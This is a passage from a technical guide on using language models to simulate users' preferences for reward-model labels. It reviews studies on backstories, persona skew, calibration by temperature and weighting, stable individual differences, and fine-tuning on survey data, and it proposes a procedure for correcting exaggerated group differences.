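The simulated partisans in these base models were too similar, which is the opposite of the problem developers usually face. Backstories moved them apart, toward the real difference. This fits the earlier finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that base models understate group differences and post-trained models exaggerate them. So a developer who labels with a post-trained model can't conclude from this table that a backstory will shrink an exaggerated gap.

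Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o backstories, along with notes the model had written about each person from the viewpoint of various experts. The simulated gap was 0.77 times the real one, but it was 3.6 standard deviations wide, compared with 2.2 among people. Even with a long life story in the prompt, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was less than half the human one.

In one result, backstories did reduce an exaggeration. People tend to overestimate how extremely the other party rates the two sides. When prompted with demographic questions and answers, Qwen2.5-72B's simulated Republicans overestimated this 3.8 times as much as real ones. Interview backstories lowered the ratio to 0.9. In Qwen2-72B, it fell only from 3.8 to 2.3. The prompt's format also had a large effect. A plain first-person biography with no life story lowered Qwen2.5-72B's ratio to 0.6.

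In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) concludes that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from telling assistants to role-play. The evidence above supports using base models to simulate how a population answers. It does not show that they can pick the answer an individual such as Diane would prefer, because none of these backstories describes the real person whose demographic facts it was matched to.

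### More model-written text, more skew

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of the profile. They created about a million profiles at four levels:

- **Census facts only.** Age, sex, race and state, drawn in realistic combinations.
- **Objective details.** A model adds entries such as income, education and occupation, some of them chosen from census categories.
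- **Subjective details.** It also adds entries such as political views, personality, lifestyle and quirks, much as in PERSONA.
- **Free description.** It writes a full portrait in its own words.

The researchers then simulated the 2024 presidential election with 1,000 profiles per state. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the profiles and cast the votes, census facts alone gave the most realistic map. Each further level of detail shifted the results to the left, and with free descriptions Kamala Harris won every state, whereas Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted to the left, although the model's training data presumably included those results. The shift also appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another voted.

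A map of winners makes the drift look larger than it is, because a few points can flip a close state. Still, predicting a Democratic win in the most Republican states requires a large error. On other subjects, simulated users with fuller profiles preferred a cleaner $35,000 car to a $25,000 one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to those questions, so it is unclear which profiles gave more accurate results.

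The wording of the profiles may explain this. Longer profiles were more positive in tone. Words such as "proud", "community" and "heritage" were common, and hardship was largely missing. By contrast, one Anthology backstory describes a hungry childhood in the backwoods. The two projects used different models and prompts, so this difference does not isolate the effect of assistant training, but it fits Moon and colleagues' reason for avoiding assistant models.

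This kind of skew harms a reward model differently than an exaggerated group gap does. It changes the shared part, *s*, of the earlier three-part model of a preference, so it does not cancel out when a developer pools everyone's labels.

### Identities invented from personality scores

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show in *The Personality Trap* that replacing demographic facts with personality scores can fail to prevent stereotypes. They gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe each person, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group of students, 79 percent of them women.

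From these answers, GPT-4o described 26 percent of the people as women, 45 percent as men and 29 percent as nonbinary. It made 99 percent of them white and almost none conservative. The researchers then changed the answers to give everyone the maximum score for psychoticism, which in this questionnaire includes impulsiveness and disregard for rules. The nonbinary share rose to 89 percent, and the LGBTQ+ share rose from 30 to 94 percent.

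GPT-3.5, by contrast, described about 90 percent of people as women in both versions and almost nobody as nonbinary. Because the questionnaires were simulated and the maximum scores artificial, the experiment cannot show how far either model was from a real population with those traits. But it does show that one personality trait was enough to make GPT-4o assign an identity. Even if a profile omits a group label, a labeling model could still stereotype the user by an identity that a model was told to fill in.

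### Detail from a person and detail from a model

Suppose a developer knows some facts about Diane, F, and a model writes further details, D, from them. Because D depends only on F and chance, it contains no information about Diane's actual preferences beyond what F already contains. In the notation of information theory,

I(Diane's preferences; D | F) = 0

Interviews and past choices do not have this limit, because they come from Diane herself. Invented detail can still be useful for creating an imaginary population with realistic variety, but the details have to occur with the same frequency and in the same combinations as among real people.

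The details a model adds to a profile often don't match how common those details are among real people. Suppose 60 percent of women who share Diane's basic facts are politically conservative, and that 80 percent of the conservatives and 40 percent of the others prefer the answer that mentions a pastor. The true share who prefer it is then 64 percent. If the model writes "conservative" into 90 percent of the profiles, the share rises to 76 percent, even if the labeling model predicts each group's preferences accurately. If the labeling model also exaggerates the effect of politics, choosing that answer for 95 percent of the conservatives and 20 percent of the others, the share reaches about 88 percent. Each added detail is another chance to exaggerate, and once it is in the profile, it looks like a fact about the person.

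The same limit applies to the model-written conversations that Zhong and colleagues used in place of profiles.

### Choosing what goes into a profile

The following steps assume that the developer can reach at least some real users:

1. Collect evidence close to the choices that the labels will cover. For advice about family quarrels, a few earlier choices between such answers and a short account of how the person handled a past conflict are better than a general self-portrait. Park and colleagues found that survey answers predicted attitudes best, while interviews were better for work, religion and well-being.
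2. Record specific events in words that leave little room for interpretation. "Asked her pastor for advice and regretted it" is better than "has a complicated relationship with her church".
3. Shorten the material. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, which kept about three quarters of the advantage over demographics. The remaining fifth still came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, so a 24-minute interview might do worse. Bullet-point summaries reached 68.7 percent.
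4. Omit group facts unrelated to the question, and leave unknown attributes blank. If a model has to fill them in, mark those entries as invented and never treat them as evidence about a real person.
5. For imaginary users, compare the finished profiles with census or survey data before generating labels. Politics, religion and hardship deserve particular attention.

### Checking the direction of change

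Detail that changes many labels is not necessarily helping. To find out, a developer can set aside some of a real person's choices and label the same answer pairs with and without the added detail. If c is the share of labels that change and q is the share of those changes that move to the person's real choice, then

change in accuracy = c × (2q − 1)

Suppose the detail changes 20 of 100 labels, 13 to the real choice and 7 away from it. Then c is 0.20, q is 0.65 and accuracy rises by 6 points. A split of 13 to 7 could easily be chance, but a split of 130 to 70 over 200 changes would be convincing.

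The within-group shuffle described earlier can also be used here. If another churchgoer's history improves Diane's labels as much as her own does, the model is learning about churchgoers rather than about Diane. The earlier checks on dissenters, group gaps and within-group spread still apply. Each label should also be generated more than once, because backstories can make answers less stable.

### Money and privacy

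Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 for the 1,052 people in the final sample, before recruitment and computing costs. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so $60 would buy at most 60 real choices from the same person. Those choices are probably a better use of the money for a single narrow task. An interview makes more sense if the developer will reuse it for many kinds of questions. Long profiles also make each synthetic label more expensive, since a full transcript with the interviewer's questions is nearly 12,000 words long.

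Detailed interviews are hard to anonymize because a life story can identify someone even after a program has replaced every name. The interviews covered illness, arrests, debts and drug use. The researchers warned participants that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve, and promised to honor deletion requests for 25 years. They have not released the interviews, and participants consented only to academic research, so a company cannot use the interviews to train a commercial reward model.

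A developer who collects similar material needs consent that explicitly covers simulating the person and training on the results. If every label is stored with a participant number, the developer can delete the labels along with the interview, but would need to retrain any reward model that has already learned from them. Collecting less avoids part of the problem, since Diane's earlier choices between answers to family questions may predict her next choice better than her medical history does, and would do her much less harm if they leaked.

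## Calibrating simulated judgments to real distributions

Calibration adjusts simulated answers until their distribution matches one measured in real people. It can stop nearly every simulated woman with a similar profile from making the same choice, but it cannot reveal what a particular woman prefers. Some methods need no human data, while others need thousands of survey answers. A personalized reward model needs the right share of each group to give each answer, and it needs each simulated person to be consistent from one answer to the next. Most methods can correct the shares, but few also keep each person consistent.

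### Asking for shares

The least demanding method is to ask the model what share of a group would choose each answer, then draw labels in those proportions. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o describes distributions better than it samples from them, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency across nine behavioral tasks. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for probabilities instead of a definite answer improved the match with human data on four of five question sets and worsened it on the fifth. Using the same temperature for both formats hardly changed the difference.

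The developer has to draw the labels from the stated shares, because the model's own choices may not follow them. *Speak vs. Know* points out that a stated distribution can score well even if sampling from the model would never produce it. Drawing from the stated shares also can't correct a wrong estimate. In Chen and colleagues' surveys, asking for probabilities made the responses realistic for the population as a whole but left many differences between groups too large.

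### Raising the temperature

Temperature, T, divides the log-odds of a choice between two answers:

log-odds after = log-odds before / T

In the running example, simulated churchgoers choose the religious answer 90 percent of the time (log-odds 2.20), while the real share is 60 percent (log-odds 0.41). Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of about 5.4 corrects this share and raises the comparison group's from 10 percent to the correct 40 percent. Estimating the temperature requires only enough human answers to fit one value.

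The same temperature flattens preferences that were never exaggerated. If 95 percent of both groups rightly prefer an answer because it is clearer, a temperature of 5.4 lowers that share to 63 percent. In the earlier three-part model of a preference, temperature shrinks the shared part and the group part by the same factor.

The correction also makes individuals inconsistent. Every simulated churchgoer now independently gives one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, so two answers from the same woman to the same question agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. The table compares this with a group whose members have steady tastes.

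| Simulated churchgoers | Share choosing the religious answer | Two answers from one woman agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 90% chance of choosing it | 90% | 82% |
| Everyone has a 60% chance of choosing it | 60% | 52% |
| 60% like religious framing, 40% do not, and each follows her taste 95% of the time | 59% | 91% |

Only in the last case do a woman's past choices help to predict her next one. In general, if p is each person's probability of choosing the answer and p̄ is the group average,

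agreement = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2 × variance of p between people

When everyone has the same p, the variance is zero, and agreement is as low as the group's share allows.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes another side effect of using a high temperature on rating scales. The high temperature spreads the answers out, but it also pulls their average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a simulated user assigns probabilities of 1, 2, 7, 80 and 10 percent to the answers 1 through 5. A temperature of 3 lowers the average from 3.96 to 3.50. Abels and colleagues multiply each probability by e^(β × scale point) and choose β so that the average returns to its original value, here 3.96. The standard deviation still rises, from 0.58 to about 1.0.

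This adjustment suits simulations whose averages are accurate but whose answers vary too little. It keeps each group's average fixed, so it doesn't reduce an exaggerated gap between two groups' averages. It has no effect on questions with only two answers, because the average is then the share choosing one of them, and that share determines the whole distribution.

### Weights and published totals

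If published figures show how a group answered, a developer can weight simulated users to match them. Suppose 60 percent of real churchgoers chose the religious answer, but 90 of 100 simulated churchgoers did. Giving each of those 90 a weight of 0.67 and each of the other 10 a weight of 4 reproduces the 60/40 split. But those 10 users, including their quirks, now supply 40 percent of the evidence, and the sample is only as informative as 50 equally weighted users. If all 100 simulated churchgoers had chosen the religious answer, no weights could reproduce the split.

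Another method, used by Bang and colleagues, changes the answers themselves with a monotone map, which moves as few answers as possible and keeps people in the same order along the scale. In the churchgoer example, the map turns a third of the religious choices into plain ones and leaves the rest alone. The map needs only toplines, the published totals for each question, when it is applied to the whole population. Applying it separately to Democrats, independents and Republicans requires tables by party, but removes the excess party gap by construction.

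The map does not specify which women's answers to change. If it changes a random third each time, women who had consistently chosen the religious answer become inconsistent. The map also leaves errors in the correlations between answers to different questions. After Bang and colleagues matched simulated answers to the survey's overall results, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as strongly correlated as real ones in one model and 2.4 times in another.

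*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses the second problem by generating whole questionnaires and adjusting the probability of each complete set of answers until the totals for every question are right. This keeps combinations of answers that correcting each question separately could break up.

### People who differ steadily

Bang and colleagues studied how to correct a simulated population without making its members inconsistent. They started from political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistent sets of views. By contrast, party explains too much of simulated people's opinions, and their opinions on unrelated issues correlate too strongly.

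The researchers then tried common remedies, such as raising the temperature, adding backstories and instructing the model not to answer like a typical group member. They measured reliability, the correlation between a person's two answers to the same question. For humans, they calculated this from a survey in which most of the 622 respondents answered 14 questions again ten days later.

With the remedies, Qwen3.8-27B's simulated people reached 33 to 59 percent of human reliability. They switched sides of the scale 15 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for real respondents. Some of this unreliability came from Qwen itself, since plain demographic profiles reached only 52 percent of human reliability. Temperature lowered that figure to 34 percent. Gemma-4-26B-A4B was much steadier with most remedies, and GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as reliable as people, so the problem depends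 on the labeling model.

Their own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), adds stable differences between people:

1. **Engagement.** The program makes 25 percent of simulated people highly engaged in politics, 35 percent moderately engaged and 40 percent barely engaged.
2. **Values.** It randomly rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important to each person.
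3. **Departures from the party line.** The profile might say that someone's views on taxes are noticeably more conservative than those of most people who share their politics. Highly engaged people have no such departures. Moderately engaged people follow their party on 48 percent of issues and barely engaged people on 19 percent.
4. **Sharpening.** The program makes each person's likeliest answer more likely, which is the opposite of raising the temperature. A 60/40 choice becomes 94/6.
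5. **Calibration.** The monotone map then matches the population to toplines or party tables.

Random answers weaken every correlation, so a method can seem to correct the excess correlations just by making simulated people inconsistent. Bang and colleagues avoided this by comparing all methods at the same reliability, 90 percent of the human level. The table gives the error in the correlations between questions after calibration to party tables. The human floor is above zero because two samples of real people also differ.

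| Survey and model | Human floor | LPP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Policy survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP had the lowest error in every case, and its error above the floor was 18 to 66 percent lower than the best alternative's. The advantage was statistically clear on the first two surveys but not on the third. Prompt length does not explain the advantage, because adding irrelevant hobbies and routines in the same format worked worse.

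In another control, the researchers left the stable differences out of the prompt and added them directly to the answer probabilities. On the policy survey, this gave an error of 1.74 for Qwen, nearly as good as LPP's 1.65, but 2.46 for Gemma, compared with LPP's 1.70. People producing preference labels therefore can't always use this adjustment in place of the prompt.

LPP has clear limits:

- **Unnamed issues.** When the profiles stated departures for three of five issues, the correlations involving the other two stayed about 1.5 times too strong. A developer therefore has to anticipate the issues.
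- **Frontier models.** GPT-6.1-Sol supplied no answer probabilities to sharpen. LPP helped when Bang and colleagues calibrated it to toplines, but with party tables the best alternative did better, because GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated departure to every question on that issue.
- **Reactions to messages.** Reading a news-style message shifted real opinions on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's demographic profiles shifted by 0.64 and its LPP profiles by 0.39 to 0.48.
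- **Individuals.** The program draws the differences at random, so they make a population realistic but say nothing about a particular real person.

All three surveys were also American and political. Nobody has tested LPP on choices between two assistant answers.

### Using a small pilot survey

Published totals exist only for questions already used in a survey. For new questions, a developer can first survey a small pilot group. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Mean* with 1,466 South Koreans who had rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19. They used 74 of the respondents as the pilot group and tried to reproduce the others' answers.

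One approach, rectification, uses the pilot to correct an average:

corrected average = real pilot average + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average for the pilot)

The weight λ is larger when the simulated answers track the real ones more closely. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this family of methods as a way to get more precise estimates from the same human sample.

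Rectification made a poor simulation more accurate but a good one less accurate. The real average rating of false claims was 2.04 on a 4-point scale. Rectification changed one simulation's average from 1.77 to 2.12. It changed another's from 2.02 to 2.11, because the pilot's sampling error was larger than the simulation's error. The method also produces only an average, so a developer would still need a way to turn it into individual labels.

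Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B on the pilot data. The version that wrote its answers as text did poorly. The other, which had an added layer that assigned a probability to each option, matched the overall distribution better than any other method. It still predicted individuals weakly, with a correlation of 0.37 between real and simulated people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

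Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on men's, women's and average ratings of how harmful 40 claims were to specific groups. On new claims, the gaps between its ratings for men and women did not differ significantly from the human gaps on any topic, while with prompting alone this was true for 70 percent of topics. The human samples were small, so the comparison could have missed some errors. Fine-tuning also produced less coherent ratings than prompting alone. The model's rating for an average person should lie between its ratings for men and women, but the fine-tuned version met only 19 percent of the thresholds on this test, compared with 44 percent for prompting.

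### Fine-tuning on large surveys

With enough survey data, a model can learn how groups answer questions in general. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of 22 American groups. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares and the predicted ones:

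loss = Σ real share × ln(real share / predicted share)

If the real split is 60/40, a prediction of 60 percent has a loss of 0, a prediction of 50 percent has a loss of 0.02, and a prediction of 90 percent has a loss of 0.31. The loss therefore penalizes exaggeration, whereas training on only the most common answer would reward it.

The researchers tested the models on Pew questions about new topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between Llama-3-70B's predicted answers and the human ones.

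| Test | Equal probability for every option | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Pew topics | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| General Social Survey | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

Across all four models, fine-tuning reduced the distance between simulated and real distributions by 32 to 42 percent compared with the best prompt. It helped groups that were missing from the training data, such as specific age groups, about as much as those that were in it. A quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement, but Suh and colleagues estimate that reaching a distance of 0.07 with Mistral-7B would take 25 times as much data as they had.

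Overall distance does not measure whether the gaps between groups became accurate. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B did reproduce one real pattern that it had missed before, in which people with similar levels of education agree more than people with very different levels. But base models tend to understate group differences, so some of the improvement may have come from widening gaps. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same training would shrink the exaggerated gaps of a post-trained assistant.

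Fine-tuning can also make simulated answers more varied. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), it raised the typical spread of answers to a question from 0.63 to 0.93 times the human spread on one dataset, and from 0.58 to 0.72 on another.

### Building preference pairs from survey answers

Suh and colleagues' models predict survey answers, not preference labels. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into preference pairs. They sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey. For each person, a language model read the demographic details and the answers to a group of related questions. It then wrote a realistic request for advice, a response that fits the person's stated values and a contrasting response. This produced about 500,000 labels.

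This method calibrates the data before labeling begins. If 60 percent of a country's respondents put family before work, about 60 percent of the labels on that subject should reflect that preference. The model only has to express the opinion each person gave, without inferring it. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey answers.

To test whether the survey answers mattered, the researchers used the same procedure to make a second dataset for India from PersonaHub, a collection of invented profiles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 5,000 pairs from each dataset and had it answer 900 dilemmas. A language model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with India's scores in an earlier study of managers. Training on the PLURAL pairs reduced the error by 18.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent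 for the PersonaHub pairs. Training on all 18,096 Indian pairs reduced it by 27.7 percent.

Real answers did better in this comparison, but it covers one country and one model. PLURAL's pairs also came from questions about values, while PersonaHub's came from general profiles, so the difference in subject matter may explain part of the result. Invented answers to the same survey questions would have been a stricter control.

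In a separate test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which answer was more typical of their country's values, and they chose the PLURAL-trained models' answers over the original model's 66 percent of the time. However, a caricatured answer could also seem more typical.

Training then removed most of the differences between countries. The models for five countries were only 18 percent as far apart as the countries were. Training for longer and on only the preferred answers raised this to 30 percent. Accurate labels do not guarantee accurate gaps in the finished model, so a developer needs to measure the gaps again after training.

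### A procedure for preference labels

No survey has published totals for the thousands of new answer pairs that a labeling pipeline produces, so the correction has to carry over from a small set of pairs that real people have judged. The following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines the methods above with the earlier three-part model.

The first step is to collect real choices on about 40 answer pairs from several topics, including topics on which the groups probably agree. About 20 people from each group judge each pair, and some of them judge again a week or two later.

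**2. Estimate the exaggeration.** For each pair, convert the simulated shares to log-odds. Let s be the average across the groups and m the difference between one group's log-odds and that average. Then fit two numbers, a and b, to the real choices:

P(a group member chooses answer A) = σ(a × s + b × m)

This is a logistic regression without a constant term, because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. If b is less than 1, the simulation exaggerates group differences. If individual differences play no role and the shared part is right, 1/b equals k, the factor by which the simulator multiplies the group part. Simulated shares of 0 or 100 percent have infinite log-odds, which can be avoided by using stated probabilities instead or by capping the shares at, say, 1 and 99 percent.

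In the running example, a is 1 and b is 0.18, so k is 5.4. With two groups, 1,600 real choices would give a 95 percent interval for b of about 0.14 to 0.23, and a corrected share for churchgoers between 58 and 62 percent. At a dollar or more per label, these choices would cost at least $1,600, a tenth of the cost of the full audit described earlier, because all the pairs help to estimate one number. The interval assumes that b is the same for every pair. If b varies, adding pairs helps more than adding people.

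**3. Shrinking only the group difference.** Suppose that on a new pair, 97 percent of simulated churchgoers and 70 percent of the others prefer the clearer answer, which also mentions a pastor. Shrinking only the difference between the groups changes these figures to 92 and 87 percent. Applying a temperature of 5.4 to both groups would instead give 66 and 54 percent, losing most of the agreement that the answer is better.

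**4. Each simulated user gets a steady taste.** The simulation draws an individual part, u, once per user and feature, such as religious framing, and adds it to the log-odds for every pair involving that feature. The repeated choices determine how much u should vary. With a standard deviation of 2 and the group part of 0.63 from the earlier example, 60 percent of churchgoers still choose the religious answer, and two answers from the same churchgoer agree about 70 percent of the time. For a real user, u is estimated from past choices instead of drawn at random.

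**5. Test on a topic left out of the fit.** Fit a and b without the pairs about one topic, such as family, then predict the real choices on that topic. Compare the log loss of these predictions with that of the uncorrected labels and that of a version with b set to 0, which ignores the groups. If the version that ignores the groups predicts better, use that version.

### Small groups and new topics

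Calibrating each group separately can replace bias with noise when the groups are small. If 20 real churchgoers judge a pair and 60 percent choose the religious answer, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's true rate runs from about 39 to 81 percent. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in survey data, where estimates of the mismatch between models and people became less certain with fewer human respondents.

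A simulation can match people's judgments well overall but poorly for a small group. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the best simulation scored 0.85 out of 1 overall for reproducing the relationships between people's traits and their judgments. Among conservatives it scored 0.40, with an interval from 0 to 0.65. If the pilot had the same share of conservatives as the other respondents, it contained only about 11 conservatives.

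Small groups should borrow from the rest of the data. A standard way is to move the common estimate only part of the way toward the group's own:

b for the group = common b + w × (group's own b − common b)

w = variance of b between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group's own b)

Suppose the common b is 0.18 and varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.1. A small group's own estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.2. That estimate then gets a weight w of 0.2, and the group's adjusted b is 0.26. Zhou and colleagues found support for this kind of compromise. With 64 questions per attribute, a cautiously updated pattern usually predicted a model's reactions to a new prompt better than the old one did.

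A change of topic is harder to handle because using a single b treats every group difference as equally exaggerated. If churchgoers and others do not differ on savings accounts but the simulated shares are 90 and 10 percent, a b of 0.18 still leaves a false gap of 20 points. Such a b also does not correct differences that the simulation reverses. Zhou and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature largely corrected the poor fit of models that reacted strongly to profiles, but did not correct errors in the order of groups.

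On some topics, the correction can shrink a gap that is already too small. Neumann and colleagues found that several newer models understated real gender differences on divisive subjects. On claims about abortion, GPT-5-mini's gap between women and men was 1.9 points smaller than the human gap on a 6-point scale. Dividing the model's gap by 5.4 would leave less than a fifth of it. A developer should therefore estimate b separately for topics with enough data, and collect new human choices before applying b to a subject unlike any in the original set.
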